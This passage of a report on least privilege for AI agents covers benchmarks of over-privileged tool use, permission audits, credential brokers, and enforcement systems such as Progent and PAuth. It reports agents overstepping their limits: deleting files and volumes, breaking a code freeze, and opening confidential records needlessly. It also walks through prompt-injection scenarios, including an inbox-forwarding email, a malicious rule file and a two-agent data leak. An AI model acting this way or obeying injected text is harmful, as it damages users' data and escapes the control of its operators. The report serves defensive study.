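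The *FORTIS* figures probably overstate the problem, for three reasons. First, the failures include empty or unreadable answers. GPT-5.5 has the second-worst failure rate for choosing skills, 51.2%, but the results for the three subject areas show that it chose too broad a skill in 30.5% of requests, less often than any other model, and gave no usable answer in another 20.7%. Second, when models choose tools, any tool, even a harmless one, counts as over-privilege if it is outside the smallest sufficient set. This may help explain why no model matched that set in more than 2.2% of the shopping requests. Third, if a request hints at a wide scope, a broad choice is partly the user's fault. Li and colleagues call such requests ordinary, but they generated them from templates and don't show how often real users write that way.

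Li and colleagues also argue that larger models are no safer, partly because GPT-5.4 failed more often than GPT-5.4-mini in every setting. But when selecting tools, GPT-5.4 was less likely to choose too much authority (43.8% of requests against 58.8%). It failed more often overall because 22.8% of its answers were unusable. Even the best models in *FORTIS* are far from reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 almost always gave a usable answer, but 47.2% of its tool choices included something outside the smallest sufficient set.

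Agents can also read more than they need. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) gave five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 55 tasks that each required one missing fact. The agent could ask the user, check a public source or open a confidential record such as a mailbox or medical file. All three options gave the same answer, yet the agents opened the confidential record in 30% of successful runs. This rose to 45% when the user was unavailable, even though the public source still worked. GPT-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, had the lowest rate at 10%, but its rate rose to 42% when it couldn't ask the user. These increases matter for anyone who leaves an agent running overnight. Telling the agents that the task was urgent made almost no difference.

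There is less evidence from agents with real access to a computer. In one example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four widely used coding agents received the same request to tidy up, and three destroyed an old .env file, a kind of file that often holds passwords and keys. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives separate scores for how far an agent exceeded what its user authorised and how serious the consequences were. ToolPrivBench's rate does not separate the two, so it counts a slightly broad tool the same as one that could wreck a database.

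None of these tests involves an attacker. Parkinson and colleagues point to GrantBox, which covers the misuse of privileges under attack, and AuthBench, which tests whether a model can write its own minimal permissions.

### Telling the agent to use less

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the agent's prompt. Yang and colleagues told agents to use the minimum necessary permissions, avoid stronger tools unless they were essential, and retry or try similar tools after an error. They found this helped three Qwen models, but less as errors accumulated.

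Parkinson and colleagues gave the same instruction to their eight models. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool too early fell from 38.4% to 9.9%, and Qwen3-8B's share fell from 56.6% to 29.8%. But Qwen3-8B still used a stronger tool at some point in 71.7% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% without the instruction. It tried more of the weaker tools first and then escalated anyway. GPT-5.2 improved more convincingly, from 16.0% to 4.8%.

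This was also a favourable test, because following the advice to retry solves ToolPrivBench's scenarios, whereas a real outage could last for hours. In *PrivacySkills*, where there was nothing to retry, an instruction to prefer the least intrusive source only reduced the use of confidential records from 30.0% to 28.9%. *FORTIS* suggests that models don't treat written limits as binding. Each skill had written limits on its use, but models failed on 71.1% to 96.0% of requests that came close to those limits.

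### Labelling the tools

An agent told to use the weakest sufficient tool still has to work out which tool that is. Parkinson and colleagues added a note to each tool's description that gave its type of access (read, write or administer) and rated its privilege from 1 to 10. They also tested an irrelevant note about response times, to check whether extra text alone had the same effect. The irrelevant note didn't reduce early escalation on any model, and it raised DeepSeek-v3.2's rate from 18.6% to 30.7%.

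The table gives their results as percentages of the 544 scenarios. "Too early" means before the agent had tried all three weaker tools. Each arrow goes from the result with no help to the result with both labels and instruction.

| Model | Too early, no help | Too early, labels | Too early, instruction | Too early, both | Stronger tool at any point | Completed with weaker tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
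| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 70.4 → 63.4 | 6.4 → 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 87.7 → 67.5 | 11.8 → 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 12.9 → 2.0 | 69.1 → 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 62.9 → 51.3 | 3.9 → 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 87.3 → 57.0 | 5.5 → 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 77.2 → 39.3 | 18.8 → 51.1 |
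| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 16.0 → 2.4 | 50.9 → 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7.9 → 3.3 | 11.9 → 20.0 |

Labels alone mostly delayed the model's switch to stronger tools. They cut Qwen3.5-397B's early use of stronger tools by 19.3 percentage points, but its use of them after trying all three weaker tools rose by 15.1 points. In one scenario, for example, the model had to publish an article. With neither labels nor the instruction, it tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With labels alone, it tried all three weaker tools before using the same stronger one. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first weaker tool, which worked.

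Biéchy and colleagues found the same pattern with different tasks and models. Labels alone reduced the use of confidential records from 30.0% to 22.7%, and adding an instruction reduced it to about 15%. The two probably work best together because the instruction gives the agent a preference and the labels show which tool satisfies it.

Even with both, Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Labels also cut the share of scenarios that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 82.0% to 45.2%. The labels in this experiment were unusually good, because their costs separated the weaker tools from the stronger ones in every scenario. When Parkinson and colleagues randomised 30% of the costs in a smaller test on two models, most of the benefit remained. This suggests that labels can tolerate some honest mistakes, but an attacker who could edit them might still steer an agent towards a dangerous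 tool. Parkinson and colleagues say that labels must come from a source that the agent's input can't change, and that labels don't replace enforcement.

### Training the model

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It cut the harmfulness score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This isn't very surprising, because the requests in ToolPrivBench are harmless and the model shouldn't refuse them.

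Yang and colleagues then trained three small models to use less privilege. They showed the models examples of good tool choices, then used reinforcement learning, in which a run earned 1 point if the model finished the task using only weaker tools and lost 1 point if it used a stronger tool too early. Over-privileged use fell to 39.71% for Qwen3-4B, 27.02% for Qwen3-8B and 18.93% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers. The models kept at least 95.8% of their original scores on three general tests.

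Those are large improvements, but in both the training scenarios and the test, the weaker tools failed once and then succeeded, so the models may have partly learned that pattern. The reward also gave 0.3 points to a run that tried all three weaker tools before using a stronger one, and ToolPrivBench's rate doesn't count such runs. Some of the improvement may therefore again come from models delaying their use of stronger tools rather than avoiding it.

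*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks in which it ran real commands in a contained environment. A rule-based program scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing things, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting effects. Each task had a limit for each kind, and only authority above that limit counted as excess, so the model was not penalized for using authority the task required.

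After training, the share of runs that the model finished without excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48% on 500 new tasks. It did well even on types of task it hadn't trained on, but those tasks used the same environment as the training. On ToolPrivBench, the rate of over-privileged use barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, and the rate fell to 38.05%. Adding an instruction lowered it to 26.65%.

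The restraint the model learned in one environment mostly failed to carry over to another until Tu and Tu trained it on similar tasks. An operator's own systems will differ from both. Training was also unreliable. Tu and Tu ran it three times and chose the best run. The other two reached only about 86% on a smaller version of their test. Nobody has shown that these methods work on the largest commercial models, which most operators couldn't retrain this way themselves.

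Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes, which limit what a program can affect. Their model still used a stronger tool too early in 145 of 544 scenarios after both rounds of training and an explicit instruction. The surest way to prevent this is to withhold the stronger tool unless the agent's work requires it.

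## How to audit what an agent can reach

An organisation can remove an agent's access to a powerful tool only if it knows the access exists. PocketOS didn't know that a token in its files could delete volumes, and SaaStr didn't know that its application had only one database. A permission audit systematically compares what an agent can do with what its work requires, and it should reveal such risks before an agent encounters them.

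| Step | What the auditor does | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists every agent and its owner | Inventory of agents, with each one's owner, tasks and location |
| 2 | Lists the credentials each agent has, inherits or could find | Register of credentials, with where each one is and who issued it |
| 3 | Works out what each credential allows | Table with a row for each operation and the resource it affects |
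| 4 | Compares those rows with the agent's tasks and usage log | For each row, the task that needs it, its last use, the length of the log and any test result |
| 5 | Traces how permissions combine | Map of the links between agents, with the file or channel behind each link |
| 6 | Removes the excess, retests and sets the next date | List of removals, evidence that each one worked, and instructions for reversing it |

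### Finding the agents and their credentials

The inventory may take longer than expected, because an employee can start a coding agent on a laptop without telling anyone. Each agent needs a named owner who can describe its tasks and is accountable for the permissions it keeps. If nobody claims an agent, it is usually safest to suspend its credentials until somebody does.

The easiest credentials to list are those people gave the agent on purpose. An agent also inherits access from the account or browser session it runs in. Amazon's Kiro worked with the permissions of the engineer who ran it, and an agent in a browser can use any site where its user is logged in. An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant to give it, as the one at PocketOS did. The auditor can look for these by logging in to the agent's account and searching every file and setting it can read for keys and passwords.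 The register shouldn't contain the secrets themselves, because anyone who stole it could use them.

An agent can use some credentials it can't read, by calling a tool that uses them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the examples of credentials built into tools and tokens kept by tool servers, the programs that supply an agent with tools. These credentials belong in the register too.

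### Working out what each credential allows

You often can't tell from a credential's name how much access it gives. In an example from the same paper, a user connects a coding agent to GitHub with an older type of token that covers every repository (a project's store of code) the user can access. The agent can then use about 40 tools in all of them, and 16 of those tools can write. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two tools, both read-only. If the user has 50 repositories, the task needs two of the roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository available to the agent.

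Google and Microsoft publish tables of the operations that each of their permissions allows, so software can do much of this step for their services. For other providers, the auditor may have to read the documentation, ask the provider or try operations on a test account. The auditor should mark any operation that changes who has access to what, because an agent that can do this may be able to give itself the permissions it lacks.

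### Why usage logs mislead

An auditor can make a first estimate of which permissions an agent needs from the owner's description of its tasks and the log of what it has done. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* advises organisations to cut permissions to fit past activity. This is quick, but a log can include access the agent didn't need and omit access it will need later.

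Suppose the shop from the earlier example has an agent that exports sales figures for a tax return once every 90 days. The auditor checks a 30-day log that starts on a random day. The log has a one-in-three chance (30/90) of including an export. If it doesn't, the permission will look unused, and removing it will break the next tax return. If the agent had 12 permissions like this, an average of eight would look unused.

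The odds are slightly worse if the need arises at random, averaging once every 90 days. The chance of seeing it in a 30-day log is 1 − e^(−30/90), or about 28%. A 90-day log raises the chance to 63%, and reaching 95% requires about 270 days of records. A task that happens once a year on a fixed date has a one-in-four chance of appearing in a 90-day log.

So an agent may need a permission it hasn't used, but may not need it all the time. Somebody could grant the permission for the day of the export and withdraw it afterwards.

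An agent may use a permission it doesn't need. In ToolPrivBench, models often called an administrator's tool when a weaker one would have worked on a second try. In a log, those calls would look like evidence that the agent needs administrator access, and so would calls it made while following an injected instruction. If several agents share a credential, the log may not show which of them used it.

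*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes using such records to recommend permission changes to an agent's owner. If the agent has needed the same extra permission in a large enough share of its recent tasks, the recommendation is to make it permanent. If a permanent permission goes unused for a whole review period, the recommendation is to remove it. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent use can show that the work requires a permission but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time.

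### How common excess permission already was

Excess permission was common long before organisations had agents, but the best-known figures should be read with caution. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites two of them, one vendor's finding that identities (the accounts of people and programs) used only 1% of their permissions, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged.

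The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's 2023 report, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments. It measures usage, so it has the weakness just described. More than 60% of the identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, and more than half were "super admins" with access to everything. The cloud platforms had over 40,000 permissions in total, so even a busy administrator who used 400 of them would have used only 1%. The figure therefore partly reflects how finely the platforms divide their permissions. For programs, the closest category to agents, Microsoft's figure is less than 5%.

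Other counts are similarly low. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions, and its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) puts use at 2%. The security company Permiso found 5.3% use across users and roles in 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*. Microsoft's 2023 report ends by inviting readers to try its permissions management product, so the company had a reason to make the problem look large. But even if these counts were several times too low, most permissions would have gone unused.

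The 99.8% figure is the share of GitHub workflows that *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) counted as over-privileged. The study collected 447,238 workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically when, for example, someone proposes a change to the code. Only about 900 of them used the setting that controls a workflow's permissions. The study counted all the others as over-privileged because GitHub's default let workflows write to the repository.

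The figure mainly shows how rarely people change a default. Some of those workflows presumably needed write access. Koishybayev and colleagues argue that most workflows should not need to change code, but they didn't check each one, and their sample favoured workflows that change repositories. Other workflows may already have been read-only, because when GitHub (2021) introduced the setting, it also let administrators make read-only the default for a whole repository or organisation, and a workflow's own file would not show that choice.

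GitHub (2023) made read-only workflow access the default for new enterprises and for new organisations outside them, but left existing ones unchanged. Auditors can therefore check whether an older organisation still gives every workflow write access, since it may do so without anyone having decided that it should.

None of these figures cover AI agents. Most excess permissions on ordinary accounts seem to go unused, but the tests in the previous section suggest that an agent would quite often use such permissions.

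### Testing a permission by removing it

A more direct way to find out whether a task needs a permission is to remove the permission and run the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for the rule files that coding agents read when they work on a project. An attacker can plant a harmful request in such a file, and Aletheia checks whether the task needs the permissions the file requests. An auditor could apply the same method to permissions an agent already has.

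In one example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and a rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to another computer first. A language model translates this rule into permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other computer. Aletheia runs the task in a sandbox that allows all three, then resets the project and repeats the task with the connection blocked. The agent still sees the upload instruction but can't carry it out. If the code passes the same tests both times, the renaming didn't need the connection.

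Aletheia tests the other two permissions in the same way, each time restoring the ones it removed before. A rule file that requests *n* permissions therefore takes *n* + 1 runs. A permission counts as unnecessary for the task if:

- the run with every permission passes the tests
- the run without this permission also passes
- the second sandbox really allows fewer operations than the first.

The third condition matters because permissions overlap. If the agent can also read the archive through a broader permission for the whole folder, removing the narrower permission doesn't remove its access, so a pass is meaningless.

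Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 rule files that contained attacks and 85 harmless ones. It flagged all 314 attacks and three of the harmless files. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. However, every run used the same renaming task and model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function requires very little access, which makes it easy to show that an upload is unnecessary. An agent that manages a company's cloud accounts would be much harder to test, because the sandbox would need a realistic copy of those accounts.

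A pass shows only that the agent completed one task once without the missing permission. Its other tasks may still need that permission. If the shop's auditor tested only the daily sales report, the permission for the quarterly export would appear unnecessary. The tests may also fail to check something that matters, such as whether the agent saved a copy of the old file. A failed run doesn't prove that the permission was necessary, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time. The auditor can repeat the run to reduce the risk of mistaking such a failure for a need for the permission.

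Testing permissions one at a time also doesn't show whether several can be removed together. Shi and colleagues describe an agent with two editing tools, either of which can rename the function. The task passes when either tool is removed, but it may fail when both are. An auditor can avoid this problem by leaving each unnecessary permission out while testing the next, so that the task has passed with the permissions that remain. But the result then depends on the order of the tests, because the auditor will remove whichever editing tool is tested first and keep the other.

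### When there is no single smallest set

A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, compares sets of permissions by the operations they allow. One set is smaller than another if the other allows everything it does and more. Two sets may both be enough for a task, with no smaller set available, while each allows operations that the other doesn't. The choice between two similar editing tools hardly matters, but sometimes the alternatives are very different.

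Xu looked for such cases in the tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's business services, had no single smallest set of permissions, depending on the type of authorisation (the highest figure is based on only 24 tasks), compared with 3.2% for Google's APIs. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so these rates don't show how often agents run into the problem in actual use.

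| Task | Sufficient permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read project details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service | bigquery | 286 | 144 |
| Same | cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 |
| Manage application registrations in Microsoft Graph | Application.ReadWrite.All | 243 | 153 |
| Same | AppRegistration.Create with Directory.Read.All | 297 | 20 |

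(Xu inferred which operations change something mainly from the type of web request, which may explain why a "read-only" permission has 61 of them.)

The auditor has to decide which kind of harm would be worse. If the agent reads messages from strangers and can also send messages, a leak may be the main danger, and the permission that reaches less data is probably better. If the data isn't sensitive but an outage would be expensive, the permission that changes less is probably better. Xu also counts how many services a permission reaches and checks whether it includes administrative powers. Either factor could decide the choice when two permissions are otherwise close.

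Microsoft's own ratings often don't distinguish between these competing permissions. Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4, but both permissions had the same rating in 67.4% of pairs for one of the two main types of authorisation and 74.4% for the other. In one equally rated pair, one permission gave access to 355 operations and the other to 11.

An agent shouldn't choose its own permissions. When Xu asked six AI models to choose the option that granted the least extra authority, they almost always avoided options that were plainly larger than necessary. But in 22.1% of 1,708 decisions, they chose an option that another matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the permission. Keeping those alternatives and the reason for the choice in the audit record lets the next auditor reconsider it if the agent's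 work changes.

### Tracing combinations across agents

Two agents can still be dangerous together even if each has the smallest possible set of permissions. Suppose the shop's support agent can read customer records and save summaries in a shared folder, but can't send anything outside the shop. A newsletter agent can read that folder and send mail, but can't open customer records. A customer could add a note to an order with instructions to list every customer's address in the next summary and send the list to a certain mailbox. If the support agent follows the first instruction and the newsletter agent follows the second, the addresses leave the shop without either agent exceeding its permissions.

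*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* describes how to find the permissions an agent can reach through other agents. The auditor draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read. If two agents can message each other directly, the arrow points both ways, because even a reply can contain an injected instruction. The auditor treats each agent as if it also had the permissions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. The organisation decides which areas must stay separate, such as customer data and outside mail, and the auditor checks whether any arrows connect them. The auditor also looks for agents that can influence whoever approves their access.

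An arrow shows that a route could exist, and is not evidence that any data has taken it. There can also be a lot of arrows, since 20 agents make 380 ordered pairs. The method therefore scores each arrow and drops those below a threshold that the organisation sets. The score comes from the two most widely separated actions that the arrow connects:

score = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth of the smallest unit in the organisation's structure that contains both resources, and *F* is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. If the customer records belong to sales and the mail system to marketing, the smallest unit containing both is the whole shop, so *D* is 0. With an *F* of 1.75, the value for the second-highest level of sensitivity, the score is 0.875. That is above the threshold of about 0.22 in the paper's own example, so this arrow would stay.

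But the shop's agents get this score only if they can message each other directly. For agents that share a file or folder, the formula uses only what the first can write and what the second can read. In the shop, both are the same folder, so the distance between them is zero. That makes the score zero, and any threshold above zero would remove the arrow. This is deliberate, because the method leaves the shared resource to local controls, but an auditor who relied on the scores alone would miss the leak. It seems safer to list every arrow and use the scores only to decide which to examine first.

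The shop could break this route by having the newsletter agent read from a folder that the support agent can't write to. If the shop keeps the link, it should note in the record who allowed it and why.

### Removing, retesting and scheduling the next audit

It is safer to remove stray credentials an agent could find before narrowing the ones it is supposed to use, because an agent that loses a permission may look for another credential.

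After each removal, the auditor should try the operation with the agent's credentials, using a test copy if the operation is destructive, and confirm that access is denied. Checking that the setting changed isn't enough, because another credential may allow the same operation. The owner should then rerun the agent's usual tasks to check that they still work. For permissions the agent rarely needs, the record should include who can restore them and how, so that a mistaken removal delays the shop's tax return by an hour instead of a week.

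Organisations should repeat the audit when an agent's setup changes, as well as on fixed dates. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* recommends redrawing the map whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change, and connecting a new tool should count as well. Fixed dates are useful because some changes happen outside the organisation. Microsoft points out that cloud providers add permissions as they release new services, so an agent with access to everything can gain permissions even if nobody in the organisation does anything.

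An agent's permissions can also grow through a series of small, reasonable additions. An auditor who compares them only with those in the previous audit may approve each addition without noticing the total, so it is worth comparing them with the agent's original permissions too.

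## How to limit API and production credentials

Once an audit has shown what an agent needs, the next step is to issue credentials that allow that work and little else. This means deciding whose identity the agent uses, how long its tokens last, what they allow, and whether the agent holds them at all.

### A separate identity or the user's own

An agent that works under its user's account can do whatever the user can, as Amazon's Kiro could. This takes no setup, and the agent can't show the user anything they couldn't already open. But the user's permissions are usually much broader than the task requires, the logs record the agent's actions as the user's, and suspending the agent may lock the user out too.

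A separate identity solves those problems, but somebody has to manage another account. It also creates a risk when several people share the agent. Suppose the shop's reporting agent can read payroll data because the finance manager needs payroll reports. A warehouse worker who can't open that data could ask the agent for a colleague's salary and get it, which would make the agent a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

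The shop could avoid this with a token that identifies both the agent and the person it is working for, if the payroll system allows only actions that both are permitted to take. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) describes such a proposal, which extends OAuth and OpenID Connect (a standard for confirming who has logged in) with agent-specific credentials. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the second should get no more authority than the first. Surapani and colleagues argue that it should be possible to trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let them contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all three.

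An identity check only establishes who is making a request. Under the zero trust architecture published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organisations should not trust a request just because it comes from inside their own network. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) treat this architecture as a general answer to the confused deputy problem. For an agent, this means checking each action separately from the model's reasons for proposing it.

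### Long-lived or expiring tokens

A token that never expires will work for anyone who finds it, however old it is. Kenney and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which counted about 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits made during 2024. The count doesn't show how many worked, but the paper also cites academic research which found that many leaked secrets stayed valid long after they were published.

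A thief who copies a token at a random point in its life can use it for an average of 45 days if the token lasts 90 days, or seven and a half minutes if it lasts 15 minutes. But an eight-hour task needs 32 of the 15-minute tokens in a row, and the agent stops working if the service that issues them fails. The agent also needs a credential to get each new token, and a thief who steals that credential can keep getting new tokens too.

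Credential expiry does little to prevent an agent's own mistakes. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even a token that expired after one minute would have lasted long enough.

A token can also remain valid after its task ends. If a job takes 15 minutes and its token lasts a day, the agent has almost 24 hours of unneeded authority that an injected instruction could use. *CreepScope* (2026) measures this leftover authority and distinguishes checking each call from maintaining least privilege over a credential's whole life. It is therefore safer to revoke the token when the task ends and treat expiry as a fallback.

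### Scope by operation, resource and environment

Suppose a company's API has 20 operations, each available in development, staging and production. An unrestricted token allows all 60 combinations of operation and environment. An agent that only reads logs and restarts services in staging needs two of them. Limiting its token to those two removes the other 58, including all 20 in production.

The number of resources a token can reach also matters. If each environment has 30 services, the broad token covers 1,800 combinations, and the narrow one still covers 60 unless the company also limits it to one service. These counts help an organisation compare two tokens for the same job, but they don't measure harm. A token that can only delete production databases covers one operation in one environment, but it is much more dangerous than one that can do anything in development.

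Using narrow tokens takes more work. An agent that moves between environments needs several, and if one is too narrow the task fails, which tempts people to issue a broad one instead. Some providers don't offer the right scope, as PocketOS may have found with its token for web addresses. Even when narrow scopes exist, developers don't always use them. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* cites a finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web requested scopes they didn't need.

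One compromise is to give an agent very few permissions at first and have it request more when necessary. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends this, as Xu notes. But frequent requests may lead people to approve them without thinking. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Those approved requests may all have been reasonable, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

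### A credential held by the agent or by a broker

If the model can read a token, copies of it may end up in conversation histories, logs, stored memories and generated code. A credential broker avoids this by storing the token outside the agent. The agent specifies which service to call, and the broker adds the token to the request where neither the model nor the agent's code can read it.

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested a broker called Security Vault. It is Corvic's own product, so this wasn't an independent evaluation. They ran code in the sandbox where the agent's code normally runs, with connections to GitHub and FRED, a source of economic data. The code searched for tokens in its settings, in 12 common file locations and in its own outgoing requests. It also called three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive, in case the broker sent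 them a token by mistake. It found no tokens, although its call to GitHub was authenticated. All 16 security probes gave the result that the team had specified in advance.

The FRED connection failed because the broker put the key in a header, while FRED requires it as a request parameter. The team scored this as a configuration failure, so it doesn't count against the 16. They didn't test what happens if a service redirects the request or an attacker controls the destination, and they didn't run an injection attack benchmark.

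A broker hides a credential from the agent but doesn't limit what the credential can do. On the team's own risk scale, which goes up to 25, the broker cut the risk from secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but cut the risk from connections with too much privilege only from 20 to 15. If PocketOS had kept its token in a broker, the agent wouldn't have found it in a file. But if PocketOS had let the agent use that connection to manage web addresses, a broker that checked only the destination would have added the token to the delete request too, because both kinds of request go to Railway.

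Brokers also put many credentials in one place. Kenney and colleagues give the example of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024, it disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets stored on its platform.

### Why permitting a tool is too coarse

Every request passes through the broker, so it is a good place to check what the agent is asking for as well as where the request is going. This check has to include the arguments, which are the values the agent sends with a call. For example, an agent might have a tool that sets how many copies of a service are running. Permission to use that tool would let the agent set the shop's search service to four copies to handle a busy afternoon, but also to zero, which would turn search off.

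Common software for building agents often ignores this difference. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. All three control which tools an agent gets, but the paper argues that common defaults treat giving an agent a tool as authorising every call the agent makes with it.

Developers often set limits only by writing instructions to the agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the rule files that coding agents read that found 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model. The agent could break those rules, just as Replit's agent broke the code freeze.

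Narrower scopes help, but they can't match the limits of every task. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bank could create a scope for transfers of up to $500, but an agent told to pay $100 could still pay $499. The bank would also need a scope for every possible recipient, and no scope written in advance can express "a quarter of my balance".

### One task under Progent

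*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's tool calls with rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model. Each rule allows or forbids a particular tool under set conditions on its arguments. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email:

1. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone. They allow the agent to search for that email and do nothing else.
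2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes new rules so the agent can read mail, look up the Slack account and post a message. These rules add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent learns that the account is called "alice". The model narrows the posting rule so that messages can go only to alice, and Progent applies this automatically.
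4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent obeys and calls the tool for sending email. No rule allows that tool, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent to try something else.
5. The agent posts its summary to alice. The call matches the rule, so it goes through.

The rule in step 5 limits the recipient but not the text, so the injected instruction could still have made the agent write a false summary, and Progent would not have blocked it.

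The model that writes the rules also reads the emails, so an attacker may fool it too. Progent therefore checks each change with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones don't. Progent applies the change automatically only if no such call exists, so a change that removes ten permissions and adds one still needs approval.

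Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Progent approved every new permission automatically in that test, so the result shows that the model usually wrote good rules, but not whether the approval step helps. The share of successful attacks was 2.5% when the initial rules stayed fixed, and zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and every added permission.

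Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so the reviewer's workload was manageable. However, a legitimate emailed request to send a Slack message arrives in the same way as a malicious request for the inbox, and a hurried user might approve both. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that malicious tool results might loosen the rules during an update. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but the user can still approve the change. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken approvals and ambiguous requests can both leave an agent with too much privilege.

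### MiniScope and PAuth

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) arranges the permissions that services already offer in a hierarchy, in which a broad permission includes the narrower ones below it. Each permission has a number for how undesirable it is. MiniScope finds the set of permissions with the lowest total that covers every call in an agent's plan, then prompts the user to approve that set.

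This should be easier to adopt than a system that requires services to change, and users have fewer decisions to make than if they approved every call. But Xu notes that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. As the audit of Google's and Microsoft's permissions showed, two minimal sets may carry different risks, and which one MiniScope picks then depends on the costs assigned to permissions. MiniScope is presumably also limited by how coarse the existing scopes are. If an ambiguous request leads the agent to plan the wrong thing, MiniScope will find a small set of permissions for that plan.

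*Beyond OAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes PAuth, a system that derives an agent's authority from the wording of the task. Suppose a user writes, "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." The user signs this text, and both banks receive it. Each bank uses a language model to translate the task into a short program, and ordinary software then works out which calls that bank should expect.

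Citi tells the agent that the balance is $1,200 and signs the answer so the agent can't change it. When the agent asks Chase for a transfer, Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms the balance is over $1,000, and calculates that the payment should be $300. If the agent tries to send $301 or pay somebody else, Chase asks the user to confirm.

PAuth prompts the user when a task is ambiguous. If the task is to email "the third address in my contacts file", the mail service can't determine the address from the text. It puts a placeholder address in the expected call, and because no real address can match it, any attempt to send the email prompts a question to the user. Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo. With the original wording, 71 ran without a question and 29 needed one. After the researchers filled in the missing details, all 100 ran without a question.

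An agent can also fill in the details by looking up the address, adding it to the task and highlighting it for the user to confirm. This is convenient, but a hijacked agent could insert the attacker's address, which PAuth would then enforce. The design relies on users to review every task carefully before they submit it.

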